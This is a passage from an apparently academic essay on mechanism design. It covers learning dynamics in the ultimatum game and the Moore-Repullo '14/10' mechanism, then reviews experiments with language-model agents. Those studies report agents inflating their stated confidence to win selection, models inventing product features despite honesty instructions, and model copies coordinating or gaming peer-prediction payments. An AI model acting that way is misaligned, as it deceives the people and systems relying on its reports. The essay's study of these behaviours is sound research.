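These dynamics allow a strategy to become so rare that it hardly affects anyone. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) shows why a little random behaviour may not solve this problem, even though a few sellers would always challenge and buyers would always have some reason to accept.

One study examined the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money and both get nothing if the responder refuses. The sum was 40 and the smallest offer was 1, so in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium the proposer offers 1 and the responder accepts. When every strategy was equally common at the start, the replicator dynamics led to an offer of 9.

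Gale and colleagues then added noise by having a small share of each group adopt strategies at random. With noise of 1% in both groups, proposers ended up offering 7. The offer fell to 3 when responders were a tenth as noisy as proposers, and to 1 when they were a hundredth as noisy. The offer therefore depends mainly on how noisy the two groups are relative to each other.

This happens because noise among proposers produces low offers, from which responders learn to accept, while noise among responders keeps reintroducing the habit of refusing. If proposers rarely make low offers, refusing them barely lowers responders' payoffs, so the habit can survive. Economists call this kind of movement drift, because payoffs have little influence on it.

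Gale and colleagues reduced the game to two offers so that they could analyse it exactly. A high offer gives both players 2. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and gives both 0 if the responder refuses. When noise is small and picks each option with equal probability, an equilibrium with high offers survives only if responders are more than about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers.

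*Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* questions how well minigames represent the full ultimatum game. This concern doesn't apply to the 14/10 mechanism, because each party has only two options once the buyer has said "low". The seller then plays the proposer's role and the buyer the responder's. Letting the report pass corresponds to making the high offer, and challenging it corresponds to making the low one.

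We can therefore apply the same method. Let s be the noise among sellers and b the noise among buyers, both small. The bad outcome persists if the pull of the noise can balance the pull of the payoffs while challenges are rare, which requires

b/s = a(1 − a)/[(12 − 17a)(2a − 1)]

for some a between 1/2 and 12/17. The right-hand side is never less than about 0.66. The bad outcome therefore survives whenever buyers are more than about two thirds as noisy as sellers, a far easier condition to meet than the 5.8 in the reduced ultimatum game. The main reason is that sellers have so much to lose. They drop unprofitable challenges quickly, which leaves buyers with few chances to learn.

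If both groups have 1% noise, for example, about 55% of buyers would accept, and sellers challenge only about one lie in 550. Lowering the noise in both groups makes challenges even rarer but doesn't change the share of buyers who would accept.

Buyers may well be noisier than sellers, because the buyer's final choice in the 14/10 mechanism has much less at stake than the seller's decision to challenge. Gale and colleagues argue that agents pay less attention when little is at stake. When they built this into their model of the full game, the offer was 9 for all 16 combinations of settings they tried.

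They also suggest that noise comes from agents who confuse one game with another. A buyer who sometimes has a low-quality good correctly learns to refuse the offer in that case. If this habit carries over to high-quality goods, the noise favours refusal and the bad outcome becomes more stable.

### Changing the payoffs to help learning

In the reduced ultimatum game, the imperfect equilibrium disappears if the proposer's payoff from an accepted low offer rises from 3 to 5. A low offer is then worthwhile even if only half of the responders accept it, so drift towards half of them accepting no longer sustains the high offer.

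The 14/10 mechanism allows a similar change. Suppose the seller's fine for a failed challenge is 1 instead of 9, and the buyer's fine stays at 9. If we count the seller's half chance of getting the good as Aghion and colleagues do, then when the quality is high, a refused challenge gives the seller 6 and an accepted one still gives 15. The average is 10.5, so the seller gains from challenging a lie even when half of the buyers refuse. If the quality is low, a refused challenge gives the seller 4, compared with 10 for not challenging, which still deters wrongful challenges.

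This works only if the noise is fairly even, because challenges can still die out if most of the confused buyers refuse. The smaller fine also makes a wrongful challenge cheaper for a seller who is careless or spiteful.

Some games don't have this problem. Gale and colleagues describe a small public-goods game in which the second player would have to carry out an empty threat about 89% of the time to influence the first. Evenly spread noise can't sustain a threat that strong, so learning leads to the subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the original 14/10 mechanism, by contrast, the buyer has to refuse only about 29% of the time to make a challenge unprofitable.

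### Solomon's dilemma and weakly dominated strategies

*Splitting the Baby in Two* (Ponti, 2000) is the formal work closest to the Moore-Repullo mechanism. It studies games for Solomon's dilemma, including Glazer and Ma's, in which, if both women claim the baby, the first pays a fine and the second has to buy it.

If the true mother speaks first, her rival can threaten to claim the baby too. Doing so would cost the rival money, so subgame perfection rules it out. But if rivals carry out the threat often enough in the early rounds, mothers learn to give up the baby at once. The threat then costs the rivals nothing, so they have no reason to unlearn it. Ponti proves that this can happen under any monotonic dynamics, a broad class in which strategies that earn more grow faster and growth rates respond smoothly to payoffs. The right outcome is also stable if play starts close enough to it.

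Ponti's remedy replaces the fine with a lottery. If both women claim the baby, one of them is chosen at random and must buy it. Suppose the baby is worth 100 to the mother and 60 to her rival, the price is 80, and each is equally likely to be chosen. The mother gains 10 on average in the lottery, so she should claim the baby whatever her rival does. The rival loses 10 on average if she enters the lottery. Learning then leads to the right outcome as long as every strategy has some share at the start.

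The lottery removes the need for an off-path threat, but Solomon must know a price that separates the two women. Ponti shows that the lottery doesn't work if Solomon has no idea how much the true mother would pay.

A related simultaneous mechanism, by Tomas Sjöström, relies on agents avoiding weakly dominated strategies. Each agent reports their own preferences and those of two neighbours. An agent's self-report affects their own payoff only if the others' reports clash in a particular way. Like a buyer replying to a challenge, the agent never does worse by being honest, but may rarely have a chance to learn that honesty is better.

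*Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics* (Cabrales and Ponti, 2000) shows that monotonic dynamics can lead everyone to agree on any false set of preferences. In its three-person example, only the third person's preferences are in doubt. The false agreement can last if the third person tells the truth no more than 3/7 of the time.

Drift usually helps the designer in this example. If newcomers in the first two roles are honest half the time, a stable false agreement remains only if newcomers in the third role are honest less than about 2.2% of the time. In the 14/10 mechanism, by contrast, the bad outcome survives evenly spread noise. So a designer can't tell from the general theory alone whether random behaviour will help or hurt.

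In some games of this kind, monotonic dynamics do remove the strategies that repeated elimination would remove. *Evolutionary Selection against Iteratively Weakly Dominated Strategies* (Bernergård and Mohlin, 2019) gives conditions under which this happens and applies them to price competition between two firms and to first-price auctions.

These results are theorems and simulations about large populations. None of them tests a Moore-Repullo mechanism with individual reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn from the rewards their own actions bring. The calculations for the 14/10 mechanism are also only predictions from a simple model. Reinforcement-learning agents could do better, because their designers can control how they explore.

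### Exploration

The results change if agents respond fully to small differences in payoffs. Under best-reply dynamics, agents who revise their strategy always switch to the best reply to current play, even if it is only slightly better. Both the Glazer-Ma game and Sjöström's mechanism then reach the right outcome, provided that every strategy starts with some share of the population. In the 14/10 mechanism, a best-replying buyer learns to accept as long as there is any chance of a challenge, and sellers eventually respond by challenging.

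An individual learner can come close to this by keeping a separate estimate of what each option earns and continuing to explore. Suppose the seller acts at random in 1% of rounds, which produces a challenge about once in 200 rounds. The seller has made 20 challenges, half of which the buyer refused, so the average payoff from a challenge is 6.5. The buyer has since learned to accept. The seller needs 15 more challenges to bring the average above 10, which takes about 3,000 rounds. If exploration stops after 1,000 rounds, the average reaches only about 8.2 and the seller never challenges again. A seller who gives more weight to recent results would learn faster.

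Too much exploration also causes problems. Sellers have to challenge at least 80% of lies to deter them, so a seller who acts at random in more than 40% of rounds can't deter them. When the quality is low, each exploratory challenge that the buyer refuses costs the seller 14 and the buyer 4. One such challenge every 200 rounds costs them an average of 0.07 and 0.02 per round.

Exploration becomes much slower once the buyer is honest. If both parties act at random in 1% of their decisions, the buyer falsely says "low" about once in 200 rounds. The seller gets little practice responding to lies, so its readiness to challenge may drift. If the seller becomes too reluctant to challenge, the buyer starts lying again, which gives the seller the practice it needs to relearn to challenge.

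A designer who controls the training can avoid most of this by starting some rounds in the middle of the game. The buyer first practises the choice that follows a challenge, with both high- and low-quality goods. The seller then practises responding to "low" against a buyer who has learned to choose well. Finally, the buyer practises the opening report. This order of training follows backward induction. The designer doesn't need to know the quality in any particular round.

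Even occasional practice of this kind can be enough. If a share r of rounds starts with the buyer's final choice, the average gain from being willing to accept is c + r instead of c, so buyers still have an incentive to be willing to accept when challenges disappear. In the model with noise, r only needs to be about as large as the buyers' noise. With 1% noise, starting a little over 1% of rounds at that choice would make challenges profitable again. However, agents who learn only while using the mechanism for real can't practise this way.

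### Patient players

Agents may also explore out of self-interest. In the bad outcome of the 14/10 mechanism, a seller who tries a challenge loses at most 12. If buyers accept, the seller gains 5 in every later round in which a buyer lies. Suppose the seller thinks there is a 10% chance that buyers accept, and that one test would show whether they do. The test is worthwhile if the seller expects at least 22 rounds in which a buyer lies, including the test itself.

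Levine and Fudenberg (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, ask which false beliefs can survive among patient people who experiment in this way. Their example is a law in the Code of Hammurabi that required a person accused of a crime to leap into a river. If the accused drowned, the accuser got the dead person's house, but if the accused survived, the accuser was put to death. The law depends on people falsely believing that the river spares the innocent.

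In their model, young people commit a few crimes to see what happens, and stop when they find that witnesses report them and they are punished in the river. Crime is therefore rare, so witnesses seldom have a chance to accuse anyone. A witness who tried a false accusation might wait years to use what they learned, so the experiment isn't worthwhile and the belief about the river survives. A belief that lightning strikes criminals would not last, because anyone could test it by committing a crime.

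Whether a false belief can survive learning depends on how far the play it concerns is from what people normally do. Levine and Fudenberg define a subgame-confirmed equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in which play is also self-confirming in every subgame that starts one step off the equilibrium path. They show that, under certain conditions, patient learners can settle on any such equilibrium, so false beliefs about play two or more steps off the path can survive.

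In one example, three players move in turn. Each can pass, or stop the game and get 1 while the others get nothing. If all three pass, each gets 2. Subgame perfection predicts that everyone passes. But if player 2 falsely believes that player 3 would stop, player 2 would stop too, so player 1 may stop first. Player 2 then hardly ever gets to move, and so has little reason to test the belief.

The 14/10 mechanism does well by this standard. In the bad outcome, the seller makes a decision in every round, and the buyer's reply to a challenge is only one step away. Patient sellers should therefore discover that buyers accept. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because it covers only games in which nobody moves twice, and the buyer may both report and answer a challenge. The reasoning is also less reassuring for long sequential mechanisms such as Glazer and Perry's, where many important decisions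 are several steps from anything the agents normally do.

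## Language-model agents

Language models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and people increasingly use them as agents to bid, negotiate and write reports. No published study appears to have run a Moore-Repullo mechanism or Maskin's canonical mechanism on such agents. The evidence comes from studies of auctions, bargaining games and schemes that reward honest reports, which test the theorems' assumptions separately. The newest models in these studies include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5, and companies have since released stronger ones.

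### Stable preferences

The theorems assume that an agent's ranking of outcomes and fines depends only on the state. In the 14/10 price mechanism, a challenged buyer with a high-quality good must prefer −1 to −2, regardless of how the court words the offer or what the seller said beforehand.

A responder in the ultimatum game makes a similar comparison. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, offered language models between 10 and 50 points out of 100. In one version, a responder who refused still got 40 points, so it should have refused 37 and accepted 45. Only one of the twelve models, the one with special training in reasoning, had its threshold there. Two moved their thresholds part of the way towards 40, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold. All twelve ran on a single consumer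 graphics card, so they do not represent the leading models.

Bin Tareaf also changed details irrelevant to the game. Listing the two actions of a prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. But changes in presentation alone altered behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes in content, such as moral language or a selfish persona.

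Mood can also affect a model's choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models refused more ultimatum offers after they were given text that induced sadness or disgust. This may only show that their training data described the same effect in people. Either way, the effect would be a problem in the 14/10 mechanism, because the buyer has little at stake in the last choice.

Preferences can also shift from one version of a model to the next. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games. In the cooperation games, OpenAI's small models fell from 50% cooperation (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano), while Google's rose from 8% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 57% (Gemini 3 Flash). The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, so OpenAI's decline may be confined to its small models. A designer who set fines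 to suit one version would still have to recheck them after an upgrade.

### Best replies in truthful mechanisms

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, so the auction tests whether agents find their best bid when they don't need to predict what others will bid.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran such an auction 30 times with each of two models from Meta. In every run, the bidder who valued the good most won it. With Llama 4 Scout, that bidder bid its exact value of 90 all 30 times. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it bid 90 once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

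The outcomes were the same because the next-highest value was 65, so any bid above that would usually win. If a rival had valued the good at 80, a bid of 75 would have lost. Efficient outcomes are therefore weak evidence that agents respond to a mechanism's incentives. The measurements also need care, since Albayaydh and Zhao's first results understated Scout's truthfulness because their program took the wrong number from Scout's answers as the bid.

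*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) reports a larger test with three bidders whose values ranged from 0 to 49. Four older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B) underbid by 0.5 to 5.3 on average. GPT-4o seems to have bid below its value out of habit. It planned to do so in 66% of cases when the winner paid the highest bid, 68% when the winner paid the second-highest, and 60% when the winner paid the third-highest, although bidding below value is sensible only under the first rule.

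These models did better when the price rose step by step and each bidder only had to say whether to stay in. The average shortfall in this format was between 0.1 and 1.2. At each step, a bidder can see that staying in is safe while the price is below its value, without working through what the others might do.

Newer models had little trouble with the ordinary version. But Zhu and colleagues also described the same rule in different words, as a "price to win" set by the other bids:

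| Model | Average error, usual wording | Average error, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.12 | 2.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 8.7 |

Claude Sonnet 5 often misread the rules and solved for an auction in which winners pay their own bids. It correctly derived the equilibrium for that auction, where a bidder with two rivals should bid two thirds of its value. A bidder with a value of 30 would then bid 20 instead of 30.

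### When accuracy is not the only reward

In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six agents each propose an answer and state how confident they are in it, and a coordinator uses the two with the highest confidence. An agent that benefits from being selected therefore has a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

A standard remedy is to score reports for accuracy, with a penalty equal to the square of the error. Suppose an agent is 60% confident, the cutoff for selection is 70%, and selection is worth 0.05 to it. Claiming just over 70% lowers its expected score by about 0.1² = 0.01, so the agent gains by exaggerating. This happens because a small exaggeration adds only a small penalty but can secure the full benefit of selection.

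The agents were two copies each of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When only selection counted, they raised their stated confidence by 22 percentage points on average, and 96% of those that could cross the cutoff by exaggerating did so. With an accuracy score, the increase fell to 7 points, but 52% still crossed the cutoff.

The audited mechanism of Zhou and colleagues first cancels each agent's benefit from being selected with an equal and opposite payment. It then charges each agent for the value the others lose because it was selected, as Clarke-Groves mechanisms do. Finally, it checks a random sample of answers and pays for accuracy and for useful selected answers. If it checks 5% of answers, it multiplies these payments by 20, so the expected reward is the same as if it checked all of them.

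In a second experiment, the agents could see the expected payoff of every report they might make:

| Payment rule | Average gap between report and belief | Reports that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score only | 0.325 | 75% |
| Accuracy score, with the selection benefit cancelled | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Full audited mechanism | 0.014 | 0.8% |

Seeing the payoffs made the agents almost perfectly honest under the two sound rules. Under the flawed rule, they crossed the cutoff more often than agents without this help did in the first experiment. Agents that are better at finding their best reply will make a good mechanism work better and exploit a bad one more thoroughly.

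The simpler of the two sound rules selected the right pair of answers in 92.5% of cases, compared with 85.5% for the full mechanism, so the extra charge did not help on that measure. Both rules need audits that reveal the truth, and the court in the 14/10 example cannot carry out such audits.

### Backward induction and credible threats

Affonso's games include a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In the last round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so backward induction predicts defection in every round. People still cooperate in the last round 10% to 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 57% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro never did, and GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

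The last round is a poor test of backward induction because nothing is left to predict. Opus 4.6 either placed some value on cooperation itself or did not compare the payoffs. Affonso leans towards the first explanation but cannot rule out that the model wasn't inclined to apply backward induction.

Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is also ambiguous. It cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and stopped in the tenth. It may have carried backward induction only one step, or it may have been giving a best reply to its opponents. Affonso tested the leading models against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move. With 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 5 for defecting against a cooperator, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect. This earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, compared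 with 14 for always defecting. The leading models also played each opponent only once per game.

These games also don't show whether a model would give up some of its own payoff to retaliate, as many human buyers did. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated only 0.3% of the time after an opponent had defected, but defecting doesn't lower a player's payoff in the current round, whereas a challenged buyer has to give something up to refuse the offer.

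*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of how language-model agents behave when repetition, reputation, mediators or contracts can support cooperation, comes closer to testing threats. The paper proves that each of these mechanisms can sustain, in subgame-perfect equilibrium, an outcome that everyone prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, as long as interactions under repetition and reputation are likely enough to continue. The agents threaten never to cooperate again with someone who has defected. In implementation theory, this is a partial result because undesirable equilibria can remain, such as constant defection under repetition.

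### Beliefs about the other agents

The buyer in the 14/10 mechanism tells the truth only if they think a lie is at least 80% likely to be challenged, so the mechanism depends on what agents expect of each other. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) asked 28 models to guess a number from 0 to 100, where the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. If all players are rational and know this of each other, they all guess 0. Each model played 50 times against humans, 50 times against other AI models, and 50 times against "AI models like you".

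Twenty-one of the models guessed much lower when their opponents were AIs. Their typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. Kim interprets this as a sign of self-awareness, but the models may just associate AI with textbook rationality.

For a mechanism, it matters more whether such expectations are correct. Here they were not, because 15 of the 28 models usually guessed more than 0 even against other AIs. If all 28 had played each other, the average would have been roughly 9 and the target roughly 6, so a guess of 0 would have been too low.

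In the 14/10 mechanism, a buyer that overestimates the seller's rationality expects a challenge and tells the truth, so the mistake could help. But a seller that overestimates the buyer's rationality challenges a lie too readily, and gets −2 instead of 10 if the buyer refuses.

Asking agents to think harder about each other doesn't reliably help. When Zhu and colleagues told the four older models to consider their opponents' likely bids, the average error rose from 3.16 to 3.93. A designer may do better with a mechanism in which agents don't need to predict what others will do. Novikov cites a result for cases where each agent's private information is a single number, independent of the others', and payoffs are linear. For any mechanism in which honesty is best on average, there is then another in which honesty is a dominant strategy and agents expect the same payoffs. The result doesn't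 help with the 14/10 goal, which no mechanism can achieve in dominant strategies.

### What a fine means to a model

In most experiments, a fine is only a number in a prompt. It works only to the extent that training has made a model act as if it wanted to avoid losses described in text. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) describes changing the rewards in one game from "points" to "cents" to give language models a reason to do well, though the models could not spend either.

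A designer who trains the model can use the fine as a training reward instead, so that behaviour that leads to fines becomes less common. The difficulty is that training usually rewards other things as well. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an agent that is rewarded both for stating its confidence accurately and for acting without human approval. Let p be the true chance of success, r the confidence it reports, and w_C and w_A the weights on accuracy and autonomy. If the chance of approval equals r and an approved action is worth 1, the agent maximises

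−w_C(r − p)² + w_A r,

which gives r = p + w_A/(2w_C). With one fifth as much weight on autonomy as on accuracy, the agent overstates its confidence by 10 percentage points, unless it reaches 100% first. Making accuracy more important reduces the exaggeration but never removes it.

Lovén and colleagues found the predicted exaggeration in an experiment with 540 configurations, and again with two more families of open models. Their method generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. This shows which answers earn the highest rewards, but full training might not have the same effect. Reinforcement learners may also rarely encounter a fine that agents never pay in equilibrium, which would weaken it as a training reward.

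The third possibility is that the user pays the fine in real money. If an agent buys goods for a company, the court can take the 9 from the company's account. The model loses nothing, so the fine affects its reports only if it tries to protect the company's money or the company changes its instructions after a loss. This is closest to an ordinary contract, but it makes the mechanism depend on how well the agent serves its user.

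Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated something similar in an online marketplace. Language models wrote product listings, and a platform that could see only customer complaints lowered the ratings of suspect sellers, which cost them sales. The penalty was

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where c sets its overall size, r is the seller's rating from 0 to 1, and D is the rate of complaints. With the values λ = 3.6 and τ = 0.075, a seller with complaints from 7% of buyers loses nothing, which protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. At a complaint rate of 17.5%, a seller with the top rating loses 0.46c and one with the lowest rating 0.10c. Trusted sellers face the larger penalty because buyers check their claims less carefully.

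The penalty protected buyers by reducing dishonest sellers' sales. But the models became much more honest only when they also received a note, after their rating had fallen, with a request to reconsider what might have reduced their sales. Stating the rule in the prompt alone did not lead them to correct themselves in the same way.

If this holds more generally, it is a problem for mechanisms that rely on off-path threats. Nobody pays the fine in the honest equilibrium of the 14/10 mechanism, so agents have to respond to a description of it. The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that showing agents what each choice would earn them could help. A court could do this for the buyer's final choice by listing the payoffs for both levels of quality, without knowing the true level.

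### Trained honesty

Developers train language models to be honest, and this training could work like the slight preference for truth that Dutta and Sen assumed. But a slight preference might not be enough in the 14/10 mechanism. Honesty has to be worth at least 1.5 to the buyer to outweigh the gain from lying about a high-quality good if half of all lies go unchallenged, and at least 4 if all lies go unchallenged.

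Some evidence suggests that incentives do not explain all of language models' honesty. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, studied rules that match people with jobs or school places according to the preferences they report. Language models reported truthfully much more often than human subjects had in comparable settings. Yet one strategy-proof rule, top trading cycles, did not always produce more honesty than a rule that is not strategy-proof. The models may have been honest by default, or because their training data described honesty as the right answer in problems like these.

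Trained honesty seems weak when lying is profitable. In Yang and colleagues' marketplace, models under competitive pressure invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, even though they were explicitly told to be honest. Zhou and colleagues' agents also exaggerated once selection depended on their reports. So a designer can use trained honesty to supplement incentives, but not yet to replace them.

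Other trained habits may work against a mechanism. Albayaydh and Zhao point to evidence that training on human feedback makes models too agreeable, and suggest this may make them concede too early in negotiations. A seller with this habit might not challenge a false report even when doing so would be profitable.

### Copies as challengers

Many systems use several copies of one model because this is cheap and convenient. The theorems assume that each agent observes the state and chooses its message separately from the others, but copies of one model may do neither.

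One problem is that the seller can't correct the buyer's mistake if both make it. Suppose each misreads a high-quality good as low-quality 10% of the time. Both misread it 1% of the time if their errors are independent, 5.5% if they share a reading half of the time and read it independently otherwise, and 10% if they always make the same errors.

Zhu and colleagues found that about 40% of the bidding plans in their main test exactly duplicated other plans the same model had written for the same value and instructions. This probably overstates how often a buyer and a seller would agree, because they would read different instructions. Still, it shows how little a model's answers can vary when a designer asks it the same question many times.

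Copies may also coordinate without communicating. In another of Bin Tareaf's experiments, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs, and each tried to choose the same name as its partner from a list of ten. They agreed quickly because they already favoured the same names. Showing each copy the list in a different order made agreement take 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models, but did not prevent it. Shuffling the options in a prompt is therefore not enough to make copies independent.

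This matters for mechanisms that rely on a single agent to dissent. If three copies see the same facts and respond in the same way, either all of them change their messages or none do, so no copy exposes a lie that the others support.

Copies of the same model might also care about the same things. If quality is high and the buyer says "low", the buyer's and seller's payoffs total 4 + 10 = 14 if the seller does not challenge. If the seller challenges, they total −1 + 15 = 14 if the buyer accepts and −2 − 2 = −4 if the buyer refuses. A seller that cares equally about both payoffs gains nothing from a successful challenge and loses 18 from a failed one, so it should never challenge. The fine creates an incentive only if the seller wants money for itself or its own user.

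Using different models for the two roles should reduce these problems, but it won't remove them if the models were trained on much of the same text.

### Paying for agreement between separate signals

Peer prediction is another way to get honest reports about facts the designer cannot check. Each agent has an imperfect signal of the facts, and the designer pays the agents according to how well their reports agree. Unlike in the Moore-Repullo mechanism, the agents don't need to know the state or what the others saw, but their signals must be related in a way the designer or the agents understand.

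Suppose two reviewers examine a computer program that is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and each independently judges it correctly 90% of the time. Their judgements match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Suppose also that each earns 1 when their reports match. If one reviewer is honest, the other earns 0.82 on average by reporting honestly and 0.18 by reporting the opposite of what they think.

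Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is always saying "sound", which earns each reviewer 1. One fix is to have them review many programs and subtract what they would earn if one reviewer's report on one program were compared with the other's report on a different program. Honest reviewers then earn 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32 on average, while two who always say "sound" earn 1 − 1 = 0.

Copies of one model can still defeat this version. Suppose half of the programs have neat code, neatness is unrelated to soundness, and both copies call a program sound whenever it looks neat. Their reports always match on the same program and match half the time on different ones, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is more than they would earn by reviewing honestly, because the designer pays for any agreement that varies from program to program, whatever causes it. Peer prediction therefore requires separate sources of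 information instead of shared knowledge.

The designer also has to keep an agent from influencing the standard by which it is judged. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) considers systems in which a language model reads advice, makes a decision and then sets each adviser's pay. An adviser's report should affect the decision but not the label used to score that adviser. The paper cites evidence that language-model judges favour text they recognise as their own, so this is a particular concern when the adviser and the judge are copies of the same model.

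Della Penna calculates that if a report can change the probability of any label by at most ε, and payments vary by at most L, the advantage of honesty falls by at most 2Lε. In the simple version of the review example, an honest report earns 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 more than a lie. With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, the advantage is still at least 0.54. If ε is above 0.32, an honest report may no longer earn more. Larger payments don't help because they increase L in proportion.

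### Whether stronger models will fit the theory better

There is a good case that they will. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini made no errors in the auctions where older models underbid, and often wrote out a formal argument for bidding their true value. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes larger models as reasoning more levels deep and, past some size, approaching equilibrium play. The 14/10 mechanism only requires comparing a few known numbers, which should be easy for a model that can prove that truthful bidding is optimal.

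Models may instead rely on what they have read. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports perfect accuracy on textbook games under ordinary prompting, but a sharp drop on newly generated ones. Adding solved examples to the prompt cut the success rate on games with two actions per player from 34% to 10%. Claude Sonnet 5's errors also show that a capable model can apply a familiar solution to the wrong problem.

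I find the first case more convincing on the calculations and the second on how models read the rules. Neither settles which goals a model will pursue. Better reasoning would not make a seller put its own payoff above the buyer's, or make two copies see different things. The differences in cooperation that Affonso found also have no simple relation to ability.

A direct test of the 14/10 mechanism would have to separate reasoning from memory, since the models' training data probably includes accounts of it. One way is to raise the price after a challenge from 6 to 8. A buyer with a high-quality good then gets 14 − 8 − 9 = −3 by buying and −2 by refusing, so it should refuse. A seller that foresees this should not challenge. Models that repeat the published solution would get both choices wrong.
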